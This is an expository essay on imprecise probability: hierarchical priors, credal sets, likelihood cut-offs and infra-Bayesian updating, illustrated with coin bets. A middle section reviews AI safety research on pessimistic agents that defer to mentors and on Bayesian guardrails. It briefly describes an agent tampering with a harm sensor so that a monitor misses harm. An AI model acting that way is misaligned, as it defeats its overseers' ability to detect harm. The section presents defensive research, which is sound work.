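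Some supporters of hierarchical priors think these priors can serve most of the purposes for which philosophers introduced credal sets, including distinguishing a well-supported probability of one half from one based on ignorance. In a hierarchical model of a football match, for example, a team's performance depends on its skill, and the agent's distribution over skill is narrow for teams it knows and wide for teams it doesn't. A probability of one half that the home team wins then summarizes the agent's beliefs but leaves out some of their detail.

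The hierarchical model also learns in cases where the credal set is inert. Updating the priors in the set separately ignores how well each one predicted the data. With a distribution over the priors, Bayes' rule takes nearly all the weight away from those that predicted badly.

Supporters of sets also point out that people often refuse to answer when asked which of two unknown teams is more likely to win. But people would also refuse to say which of two unnamed German cities is larger, and a distribution over possible sizes explains that refusal well enough, because identical distributions for the two cities give no basis for an answer. The same explanation works for the teams if the agent has a distribution over each team's chances. Supporters of hierarchical priors defend the arbitrary numbers at the top on practical grounds: no agent can learn without some assumptions, so one that waits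 for a fully justified prior will never start.

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, suggests how a defender of credal sets could deal with the learning problem. He regards a credal set as an imperfect model of a belief with vague boundaries, and assumes that the character of a belief should match the character of the evidence. An agent with no evidence about a proposition should then have no degree of belief in it, so the set from 0 to 1, which evidence can't narrow, is never the right starting point. The proposal doesn't provide another starting point, and Lyon acknowledges that the matching principle needs more work.

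Lyon also ran an experiment in which 350 people answered 30 questions about future events, giving a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess for each. When he gave more weight to the best guesses of people with narrower intervals, the Brier score of the group's forecast (the squared error of its probabilities) improved by an average of 7.6% over an equally weighted forecast. Using the midpoints of the intervals instead of the best guesses improved it by 4.8%. The intervals therefore contained useful information that the best guesses lacked. However, a narrow interval could just as well summarise a narrow second-order distribution, so the experiment doesn't favour sets over hierarchical priors.

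It may be impossible to settle the question by watching which gambles people accept. In *Lower Desirability Functions*, de Cooman (1999) considers a modeller who is unsure which gambles another person would accept and states a lower probability of acceptance for each. He proves that these statements have the same consequences for behaviour whether the modeller assumes the person has a single distribution or a credal set. His model also allows imprecision at the second level, so the agent need not choose exact numbers there.

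Hierarchical priors can't account for the preferences people show in Ellsberg's urn problem, because an agent that averages over its second-order prior will bet as if it had a single distribution. The second level can make an agent cautious about a single bet only if the agent's decision rule doesn't reduce the two levels to one distribution.

### Smooth ambiguity

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed such a rule in 2005. The agent calculates an option's expected utility under each model, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages these using its second-order weights, which gives w_1 × φ(E_1) + ... + w_k × φ(E_k). If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes options whose expected utility varies from model to model. With φ(x) = −e^(−10x) and equal weights on A and B, the agent values the bet the same as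 a sure payment of 0.57 and declines it. If it knew the coin's bias was 0.7, it would value the bet at 0.7 and accept. This rule therefore distinguishes "A or B" from their even mixture on the first toss. After nine heads and one tail, the bet is worth 0.82 and the agent accepts it. The main difficulty is choosing φ, since replacing the 10 with 1 raises the initial value to 0.68 and reverses the decision.

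### Likelihood cut-offs

Another approach is to discard the least plausible models and take the worst case over the rest. Cattaneo (2009), in *A Generalization of Credal Networks*, measures plausibility by likelihood, which does not require a prior. Each distribution P in the agent's set has a likelihood lik(P). When the agent observes an event E, it updates every P by Bayes' rule and sets

new lik(P) = old lik(P) × P(E)

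If two distributions become identical after the update, the agent keeps the larger of their likelihoods. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, and equal likelihoods express ignorance. To obtain a range of probabilities, the agent keeps the distributions whose likelihood is at least α times the highest. In many statistical problems, setting α = 0.1465 gives a range that contains the true value about 95% of the time.

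Cattaneo gives an example similar to the coin. An urn contains a white ball, a black ball and a third ball that could be either colour, and an agent draws balls with replacement. If the agent uses the convex hull of the two possibilities without likelihoods, the range for the probability of black stays at 1/3 to 2/3 however many balls are drawn. With likelihoods and α = 0.1465, the range is 0.389 to 0.667 after five black and two white draws, and 0.651 to 0.667 after 15 black and eight white.

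We can apply the same cut to the coin. If the agent's set is just {A, B}, it drops B once the data favour A by a factor of more than 1/0.1465, or about 6.8. Four heads in a row favour A by a factor of 10.5, so the worst-case value of the bet rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the set also contains all the mixtures, the agent still drops B but keeps some mixtures with a small initial weight on A, so the worst case is only 0.65. A worst-case agent that uses likelihood cuts can therefore distinguish two models from their mixtures, which the agent in the second section could not do because it kept every member of its set.

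The cut can exclude the true model by bad luck. With only A and B in the set, the chance of this ever happening is at most α, or about 15%. A smaller α makes the agent safer but slower to learn.

Some earlier updating rules delete models permanently. Cattaneo warns against this because later data may make a discarded model the most plausible one. After four heads followed by four tails, for example, the data favour B by about 60 to 1, but an agent that had deleted B after the heads would continue to bet. Cattaneo's agent keeps every distribution along with its likelihood and applies the cut again each time, so it brings B back.

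### Second-order weights on a credal set

An agent can also keep a whole credal set and put a probability distribution over its members. Karlsson and Sundgren (2013), in *Second-Order Credal Combination of Evidence*, do this with a version of the Dirichlet distribution that respects lower bounds on the probabilities. For a coin with a bias between 0.5 and 0.9, a symmetric version has a density proportional to

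(p − 0.5)^(a − 1) × (0.9 − p)^(a − 1)

Setting a = 1 makes every bias in the interval equally likely, and a large a concentrates the weight near 0.7. As a approaches zero, the weight moves to the two ends, and the limit is "A or B" with equal weights. The credal set is the same in all these cases, so only the second level distinguishes the two models from their mixtures.

Karlsson and Sundgren use the extra level to correct a problem with combining evidence from two sources. Suppose there are three possible states. One sensor's evidence gives at least 0.7 to the second state, the other's gives at least 0.7 to the first, and each gives at least 0.01 to the remaining states. Neither can give the third state more than 0.29. To combine the evidence, the agent multiplies the two sensors' values for each state and rescales the products to sum to 1. If the sensors' values are (0.01, 0.70, 0.29)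 and (0.70, 0.01, 0.29), the third state ends up with 0.86. The combined credal set therefore includes distributions that make the third state very likely, although the evidence from both sensors was against it.

When Karlsson and Sundgren sampled from the sensors' sets using three second-order distributions, the combined evidence was concentrated well away from the third state. They conclude that the plain credal set can greatly overstate the imprecision. The result depends on the second-order distributions the sensors provide. For decisions with a serious risk, Karlsson and Sundgren suggest also keeping the extremes of the set.

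One decision rule for such hierarchical credal sets samples distributions from the set and considers their relative entropy from the set's weighted centre. In a simple classification task, it performed better than a credal classifier that ignored the second-order distribution. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test, and someone still has to specify the second-order distribution.

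### The worst case over the most probable models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use posterior weights to decide which models to guard against. Their agent ranks its models by posterior weight and includes them one by one until their total weight exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy that maximizes

the minimum, over the included models, of expected discounted future reward

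With β = 0.95 and equal initial weights, the agent at first considers both A and B and declines the bet. Six heads in a row raise the weight of A above 0.95, so the agent then considers only A and bets. The table gives the value of a bet under this rule and the others.

| Rule | Before any toss | After four heads | After nine heads and one tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
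| Smooth ambiguity, φ(x) = −e^(−10x) | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Likelihood cut on {A, B} | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood cut on the hull | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Most probable models, β = 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Worst case over the whole hull | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Cohen and Hutter designed their rule for environments with traps, where a pessimistic agent may never try a better option. They therefore give the agent a mentor, such as a human operator, who can choose actions on its behalf. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one mentor model from its posteriors and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

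Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is in a countable class of models with positive prior weights, that the mentor's policy is in a similar class, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, the agent's policy eventually has at least as much value as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They do not say how quickly this happens.

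Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as a catastrophe that the designers never thought to describe. For every such event within a certain limit of computational complexity, the agent's class includes an altered model that matches the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no data can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the altered model stays among those the agent guards against. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

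(1 − β) / (the altered model's prior weight)

If that weight is one in a million, a failure probability of 1% requires β = 1 − 10⁻⁸. The theorem does not rule out that the mentor causes E, so it is only as reassuring as the mentor is trustworthy. The agent also avoids useful novelty as well as harmful novelty.

### Later work on mentors and abstention

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar results with an agent that does average over its models. Its caution comes instead from the rewards those models allow, which can be as low as −L for some large L, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent used to high rewards then has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. With L = 100, for example, it would not give up a guaranteed reward of 0.9 for a chance of 1 if the probability of −100 were above about 0.1%.

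This agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. The number of steps, out of the first T, on which it falls short of its best mentor by more than a fixed margin grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3). This bound excludes mentors that the agent almost never consults. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that simple unprecedented events happen first under a mentor's control, with a tighter bound than the 2020 agent's. Both proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, and the agent is incomputable in the general case. The work suggests that an agent can be cautious about novelty without keeping the second level, if its designers build the caution into the payoffs.

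Other researchers have replaced the posterior with a simpler test of familiarity. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent follows its usual algorithm when the current state is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when inputs look unfamiliar. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Plaut proves that no agent can achieve this if every input is far from anything familiar, because there is no safe way to explore.

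### Cautious bounds on the probability of harm

A verifier that checks an AI system's plans could also use the posterior to select a worst case. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and others imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the other members can outvote a correct member who predicts disaster. Using only the highest estimate is safe, but it lets members with implausible theories block plans. The paper's bounds lie between these two approaches.

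For data that are independent draws from one distribution, they select the theory that maximizes

posterior weight × probability of harm

With enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one this theory predicts, although the result doesn't specify how much data is enough. Suppose a plan has a 0.01% risk of harm under A and a 5% risk under B, and the specification allows at most 0.1%. The risk is 500 times higher under B, so the rule selects B and rejects the plan until the data favour A by more than 500 to 1. That takes 11 heads in a row if the weights start equal. If the plan has no risk under A, as in the first section, the rule always selects B, because no sequence of tosses reduces B's weight to zero.

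For other kinds of data, they guard against every theory in a set. A theory belongs to the set if

its posterior weight ≥ α × (the total weight of all theories ranked at or above it)

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set, so the highest risk in the set is an upper bound on the true risk. With equal prior weights on A and B and δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.005, say 0.004. After ten heads and one tail, the average risk of the first section's plan is 0.07%, so an averaging verifier would accept it. The cautious verifier keeps rejecting it until B leaves the set, after 13 heads and one tail.

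Both bounds require the true theory to have a positive prior weight. The bound on harm also becomes less useful as the list of theories grows, because α has to shrink with the true theory's prior weight. In the accompanying experiment, an agent chooses among ten actions whose rewards depend on an unknown string of ten zeros and ones, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. The 1,024 possible strings have equal prior weights, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires α to be below about 0.00005.

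Over 10,000 games, guardrails with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With moderate values of α, the cautious guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the posterior, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. In this small test, keeping the theories separate had no clear advantage over averaging, except when α was so low that the agent could hardly act.

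The case for keeping them apart is stronger when the data cannot distinguish the theories. Suppose one theory says harm means that people are hurt, and another says it means that a sensor records people being hurt. As long as the sensor works, the two theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights never changes. An averaging verifier's response to a plan to tamper with the sensor therefore depends on the prior. With a small enough α, the cautious verifier is likely to keep both theories in its set. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the verifier can reject the plan before any tampering occurs.

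The paper lists several open problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to find the most alarming plausible theory quickly enough. A later project involving some of the same researchers instead addresses whether a trained predictor would report the posterior honestly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system to approximate the posterior probabilities of statements, without ever rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the system predicts that giving it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with staying silent.

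They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if, among other assumptions, such predictors are rare to begin with. But they measure harm by the posterior, not by the true theory. If most of the posterior weight is on theories that omit a hazard, a perfectly honest predictor will miss it too, even if a theory with little weight predicts it.

### Learning a second-order distribution from data

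All of these rules need a source of second-order weights or likelihoods. Some neural networks are trained to learn them, for example by outputting a beta distribution over the probability of heads instead of a single probability. In papers from 2022 and 2023, Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman showed that the usual training method, minimizing loss on observed outcomes, does not reward a network for representing its second-order uncertainty faithfully.

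The coin example shows why. Suppose 70% of the tosses in the training data are heads, and a network can report either "certainly 0.7" or "0.9 or 0.5 with equal weights". If the loss is the log loss of the mean prediction, both reports score the same because both have a mean of 0.7, as in Savage's reduction. If the loss is instead the average of the log losses of the biases in the report, "certainly 0.7" has a loss of 0.61 per toss and the other report has a loss of 0.73. The network then does best by putting all its weight on one bias, however little data it has seen. Designers can add a penalty for narrow distributions, but the spread then depends on the size of the penalty they choose.

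De Finetti's theorem suggests that it would help to have training data in which each coin is tossed more than once. If each coin is tossed only once, the data contain information only about the mean. With two tosses of each coin, two heads come up in 53% of the pairs if half the coins follow A and half follow B, but in 49% if every coin has a bias of 0.7. A network trained to predict pairs could therefore learn how common each kind of coin is. For a coin from an unfamiliar source, it would still need a prior that the data do not provide.

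## Infra-Bayesian mixtures of convex hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian mixture has two levels, like a hierarchical prior, but its lower level consists of credal sets instead of single distributions. If convex hypothesis i has weight w_i and gives policy π the credal set h_i(π) of distributions over histories, then

v_i(π) = the minimum, over P in h_i(π), of the expected total payoff

value of π = w_1 × v_1(π) + ... + w_k × v_k(π)

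In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy". In a mixture, chance picks the hypothesis, and Murphy then picks a distribution from that hypothesis's credal set, knowing the agent's policy. Murphy doesn't have to be a real opponent, and if nobody is working against the agent, the agent will typically get more than the guaranteed amount.

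### One bet under three rules

Suppose the agent isn't sure of the exact biases in models A and B. It replaces A with a hypothesis A*, under which the probability of heads is anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, and B with a hypothesis B*, under which it is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Under both hypotheses, the probability may change from toss to toss within its range. As before, the agent can bet on heads or take a sure 0.6.

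The worst case for the bet is 0.85 under A* and 0.4 under B*. With equal weights, the bet is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.625, so the agent bets. If the agent merged the two hypotheses into one, the worst case would be 0.4 and it would take the sure payment. Ordinary averaging would also require weights inside the intervals. If the agent considers every bias in an interval equally likely, the bet is worth 0.9 under A* and 0.5 under B*, or 0.7 overall.

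| Rule | Between A* and B* | Inside each hypothesis | Value of the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Worst case | Worst case | 0.40 | Sure payment |
| Mixture | Equal weights | Worst case | 0.625 | Bet |
| Ordinary averaging | Equal weights | Equal weights | 0.70 | Bet |

If A* has weight p, the bet is worth 0.4 + 0.45p under the mixture. The agent therefore bets if p is above 4/9, or about 0.44. With the exact models A and B, a weight above one quarter was enough. The threshold is higher here because the agent assumes the lowest bias in each interval.

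The worst case inside a hypothesis can change with the plan. A ticket that pays 1 on tails is worth at least 0.05 under A* and 0.4 under B*, so the mixture values it at 0.225. Valued separately, the heads and tails tickets are worth 0.625 + 0.225 = 0.85, although together they pay exactly 1. The sum is below 1 because Murphy picks a low probability of heads when the agent values the heads ticket and a high one when it values the tails ticket. A Bayesian's values for the two tickets always add up to 1.

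If each interval is a single point, Murphy has nothing to choose. Every v_i is then an ordinary expected value, and the mixture is the same as Bayesian model averaging.

### The mixture is itself a credal set

There is a single credal set whose lower expectations equal the mixture's values. To construct it, take one distribution from each hypothesis, average them with the hypothesis weights, and collect the results for every possible selection. For A* and B* with equal weights, the set is

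{0.5 × P + 0.5 × Q, for every P in A* and every Q in B*}

The lowest expected payoff in this set is half the lowest in A* plus half the lowest in B*, because any P can be paired with any Q. For one toss, the set contains every heads probability from (0.85 + 0.4)/2 = 0.625 to (0.95 + 0.6)/2 = 0.775. The union's convex hull runs from 0.4 to 0.95.

For several tosses, the agent must average distributions over whole histories. The lowest probability of two heads in a row is 0.85² = 0.7225 under A* and 0.4² = 0.16 under B*, so it is about 0.44 in the mixture. If the agent instead allowed any probability from 0.625 to 0.775 at every toss, the lowest would be 0.625², or about 0.39. It also could not learn, since its interval would be the same after any number of heads. Over a long game, this agent can guarantee only 0.625 per round. An agent with the true mixture can guarantee an average of nearly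 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.725 by betting only when more than 70% of the tosses so far have landed heads. This works because, in the long run, the share of heads stays at or above about 0.85 under A* and at or below about 0.6 under B*, even if the probability changes from toss to toss.

The agent's decisions depend only on the averaged set, so two agents that reach the same set from different hypotheses will act the same way. For a single toss, an equal mixture of the intervals from 0.65 to 0.75 and from 0.6 to 0.8 also gives the interval from 0.625 to 0.775, as does a single hypothesis with that interval.

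Regret does depend on how the agent divides the set into hypotheses. Let V_i be the most that any policy can guarantee under hypothesis i, and measure regret under i by V_i − v_i(π), which is the regret against the worst distribution that i allows. Bayes regret is then

w_1 × V_1 + ... + w_k × V_k − the mixture's value of π

Only the value of π comes from the averaged set. The other terms form a benchmark that depends on the division. For example, the best guarantee is 0.85 under A*, from betting, and 0.6 under B*, from the sure payment, so the benchmark is their average, 0.725.

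| Hypotheses for one toss | Benchmark | Bayes regret of betting | Bayes regret of the sure payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.95, and 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.725 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 0.65 to 0.75, and 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.625 to 0.775 only | 0.625 | 0 | 0.025 |

Betting beats the sure payment by 0.025 in every row, as it must if the decisions are the same. But knowing which hypothesis is true would let an agent do better only in the first row.

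The same is true for a game of any length. If we treat the averaged set over whole histories as a single hypothesis, the best policy has zero regret by definition. If we divide it into A* and B*, the same policy has some regret because it takes time to find out which hypothesis is true. We need the division to ask whether the policy learns, even though it doesn't change what the policy does.

### Environments that make no difference

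An agent that judges policies by their worst case may be unable to distinguish a set of environments from the same set with its mixtures added. Diffractor and Vanessa point out that the agent may also be unable to detect the addition of an environment that is not a mixture. Suppose the agent presses a button marked 0 or 1, and a screen then shows 0 or 1. One environment shows the number the agent pressed, and another shows the opposite number. With both in the set, the screen could show either number, whichever button the agent presses.

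We can now add an environment in which the screen always shows 0. This environment is not a mixture of the other two, because in any such mixture the probabilities of seeing 0 after pressing 0 and after pressing 1 add up to 1. Adding it still doesn't change the worst case of either action, since the agent already had to allow for a 0 after either button.

The agent could detect the extra environment by pressing a button at random. If a 1 on the screen gives a reward of 1, this guarantees an expected reward of one half in the first two environments but nothing in the third. Diffractor and Vanessa consider only deterministic policies and treat using a random number generator as an action. This allows for the generator to be biased, or for the environment to read or influence it.

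They therefore treat the rule that assigns a set of distributions to each policy as more fundamental than a list of environments. Convex hypotheses are rules of this kind, so they do not represent differences between lists of environments that no policy could reveal.

### Conditioning each member can undo a good plan

So far, the agent has chosen a complete policy before seeing anything. To decide again after each observation, it needs a way to update its credal sets. Applying Bayes' rule to every member of a set can lead the agent to abandon a good plan, as the two-coin example of dilation showed. An example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows more clearly what is missing.

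An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent assigns no weights to the two environments and does not randomize.

| Says after heads | Says after tails | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
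|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The best policy is to say "tails" however the coin lands, which guarantees 0.5. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent conditions each environment on this. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer "tails". If it says "heads", it follows a policy that guaranteed only 0.25 at the start.

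Economists call this rule full Bayesian updating, and it allows no inference about which priors are plausible. Kovach (2021) contrasts it with maximum likelihood updating, which selects among priors in an extreme way, keeping only those that made the observation most likely. Kovach characterizes a general rule that includes both as special cases, in which the agent drops the priors below a likelihood threshold and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. This resembles Cattaneo's likelihood cut-off. But no threshold can separate COPY from REVERSE HEADS, because heads is equally likely in both.

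The agent no longer takes into account what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. If it says "tails" after tails, that branch contributes 0.5 to its expected payoff in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Because the tails branch already contributes more in COPY, the better answer after heads is "tails", even though that answer earns nothing in COPY. The last two rows of the table show the opposite case, where the agent would mistakenly have said "heads" after tails. The tails branch then contributes nothing in COPY, so the better answer after heads is "heads".

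### Infradistributions

To keep this information, the infra-Bayesian framework replaces each probability distribution with a pair (m, b). Here m is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a constant equal to the expected payoff from histories that did not happen. The value of a payoff f under the pair is the total of f weighted by m, plus b. An *infradistribution* is a closed convex set of such pairs that meets further technical conditions, and its value for f is the minimum over the set. A credal set is the special case in which every pair needed to find the minimum has an m with total 1 and a b of 0. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend as an introduction, mostly keeps to this simpler case.

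After heads, COPY becomes a pair with a total measure of 0.5 and a constant of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS becomes a pair with a total measure of 0.5 and a constant of 0.25. The two possible answers then have these values:

- "Heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25.
- "Tails" is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5.

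These are the same worst cases as in the original table, so the agent still says "tails".

The measures keep their reduced totals at this stage because the agent needs to know what probability each one gave the observation. If the agent rescaled each measure separately to a total of 1, one that gave the observation a probability of 0.01 would end up with the same total as one that gave it 0.99. The agent therefore rescales only once, using the same numbers for the whole set.

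We can write the complete update as a formula. Let E be the observed event, and let g be the payoff the agent would have received if E had not happened. Write L(f; g) for the lower expectation of a payoff that equals f if E happens and g otherwise. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the updated value of f is

L(f | E, g) = [L(f; g) − L(0; g)] / [L(1; g) − L(0; g)]

In the example, L(0; g) is 0.25 and L(1; g) is 0.75. The updated value of saying "heads" is therefore (0.25 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0, and the updated value of saying "tails" is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5.

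The formula shows why plans stay consistent. L(f; g) is the original value of a complete plan that earns f if E happens and g if it doesn't. The update subtracts one number from this value and divides the result by a positive number, and neither number depends on f. The update therefore can't change the order of two plans that differ only in what the agent does after E.

With a single probability distribution, the payoffs from outside E add the same amount to every term, so g cancels and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. It doesn't cancel for a larger set, because changing g can change which member is the worst case.

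The formula also prevents the sure loss in the two-coin example, where the agent paid 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coins match, then sold it for 0.1 after seeing the first coin. If the second coin lands heads with probability p, keeping the ticket earns p/2 on the branch where the first coin lands heads and (1 − p)/2 on the tails branch, which adds up to one half for every p. Selling after heads would earn 0.05 on the heads branch plus (1 − p)/2 on the tails branch, a total that could be as little as 0.05. The agent therefore keeps the ticket after heads, as long as it would also have kept it after tails.

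Unlike rectangularity, the infra-Bayesian update avoids the loss without adding distributions in which one coin influences the other, but the agent has to remember what it would have done on branches that did not occur.

Infradistributions also require a small change to the duality between sets and lower expectations. For a credal set, multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the lower expectation by the same number. This is no longer true when some of the constants are positive. After the update, for example, saying "tails" has a value of 0.5. The worst case is COPY, where the payoffs after heads are zero and the rescaled constant is 0.5, so doubling those payoffs would leave the value at 0.5. Infradistributions replace the scaling rule with the weaker requirement that the value of an average of two payoffs be at least the average of their values. With this change, infradistributions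 and rules for valuing payoffs still match one to one.

### How the weights change

When the agent has a mixture of several hypotheses, it can update them separately and then adjust their weights. A theorem of the framework, a counterpart of Bayes' rule, states that the new weight of hypothesis i is proportional to

w_i × [L_i(1; g) − L_i(0; g)]

where L_i is the lower expectation under hypothesis i. The factor in brackets measures how much the hypothesis's guaranteed payoff depends on what the agent earns after E. If the hypothesis is a single model, the factor is the probability of E, as in Bayes' rule.

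If g is a constant, the factor is a weighted average of the lowest and highest probabilities that the hypothesis gives to E:

(1 − g) × lowest probability + g × highest probability

In the coin example, suppose the agent watches one toss without betting, then chooses between betting on the second toss and taking the sure 0.6. If it plans to take the sure payment after tails, then g = 0.6. The table shows the factors for a head on the first toss and adds a hypothesis C*, under which the probability of heads can take any value from 0 to 1 at each toss.

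| Payoff if the toss had landed tails | Factor for A* | Factor for B* | Factor for C* | New weight of A* against B* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.68 |
| g = 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| g = 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.61 |

With exact models A and B, the weight of A after one head was also about 0.64. The differences between the rows grow as evidence accumulates. After nine heads and one tail, the odds in favour of A* rise by a factor of about 110 if g = 0 and about 16 if g = 1, compared with 40 for the exact models.

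The weight of C* depends far more on g. If g = 0, a single toss eliminates C*, because its lowest probability for any result is 0. If g = 1, C* has the largest possible factor, and its weight rises after every toss. The weights measure how much is at stake under each hypothesis, given what the agent would have earned otherwise, rather than how well the agent thinks each hypothesis explains the data.

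An agent with no interest in branches that did not happen still has to choose a value for g. With g = 0, which seems natural, the worst case tends to come from the distributions that made the observation least likely, because these reduce the payoff most. With g = 1, it tends to come from the distributions that made the observation most likely, which is more sensible if the agent wants to learn from what it saw. But the agent is guaranteed to stick to its plan only if g is the payoff it would actually have received on the other branches.

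Returning to the game with g = 0.6, we can compare the agent's plans at the start:

| Plan after watching one toss | A* | B* | Equal mixture | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| Bet only after heads | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.646 | 0.48 |
| Always take the sure payment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.60 |

The agent with the mixture does best by choosing between the bet and the sure payment based on the first toss. The agent with the union still takes the sure payment either way. If the first toss lands heads, the value under the updated mixture is 0.715 for betting and 0.650 for the sure payment. The update increases the gap between the two plans from 0.046 to 0.065 by dividing it by 0.715, the average of the two factors. The updated values rank the two actions correctly, but they aren't amounts of money, since they also include part of what the agent would have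 earned after tails.

### Hypotheses under which nothing matters

Suppose one of the agent's hypotheses is that whoever runs the game might refuse to pay anything, even the "sure" payment. Under this hypothesis, every plan has a worst case of 0. In a mixture, the hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every plan, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. Even if it has a weight of 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 divided equally between A* and B*, the bet is worth 0.00625 and the sure payment 0.006, so the agent still bets. If the agent instead took the union of the three hypotheses, every plan would be worth 0 and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

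Updating on an observation can also remove a hypothesis. If L_i(1; g) equals L_i(0; g), hypothesis i guarantees the same amount whatever the agent earns from that point on, so its factor is zero and the update removes it. Ordinary Bayesian updating removes a hypothesis only if the observation was impossible under it, but an infra-Bayesian update can also remove one because Murphy would always have chosen a different history.

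A vague hypothesis can still affect a decision. C* makes no predictions about the coin, so the bet's worst case under C* is 0, while the sure payment is still worth 0.6. If the agent gives C* a weight of c and divides the rest equally between A* and B*, the bet is worth (1 − c) × 0.625, and the agent takes the sure payment if c is above 0.04. A small weight on C* is enough to reverse the decision because the mixture uses the bet's worst-case value under C*.

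The influence of such a hypothesis can disappear as the game goes on. Suppose the agent weights A* at 0.6 and C* at 0.4, and can now bet on each of two tosses. Its total payoff is the sum over both rounds.

| Plan | A* | C* | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payment twice | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Bet, then bet again only after heads | 1.66 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Bet once, then take the sure payment | 1.45 | 0.60 | 1.11 |

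The best plan is to bet, continue after heads, and take the sure payment after tails. If the first toss lands heads and the agent conditions every member of each set but keeps its weights, the second bet is worth 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.51, so it takes the sure payment of 0.6. It has then followed the third plan, which is worse than never betting. To continue betting, it would have to raise the weight of A* above about 0.71, but C* doesn't give heads a definite probability from which the agent could work out whether to do so.

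The infra-Bayesian update avoids this problem. Under C*, the worst history starts with tails, after which the agent takes the sure payment and ends with 0.6. If the first toss lands heads, the agent already has 1 and can't end with less, so its later choices don't change the 0.6 that C* guarantees. C* therefore adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the value of each remaining plan, and the choice depends only on A*, which favours betting again. This would be true for any positive weight on A*, although with a much smaller weight the agent wouldn't have made the first bet.

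### Credal sets of weights

The mixture still requires exact weights on the hypotheses. An agent that can't supply them can use an *infraprior*, which is a credal set of weightings. The value of a policy is then

the minimum, over the weightings w in the set, of w_1 × v_1(π) + ... + w_k × v_k(π)

If the set contains only one weighting, the infraprior is the mixture. If it contains every weighting, Murphy can put all the weight on the hypothesis that is worst for the policy, so the value is the smallest v_i(π), as with the union. An infraprior can therefore be a mixture, a union, or anything in between.

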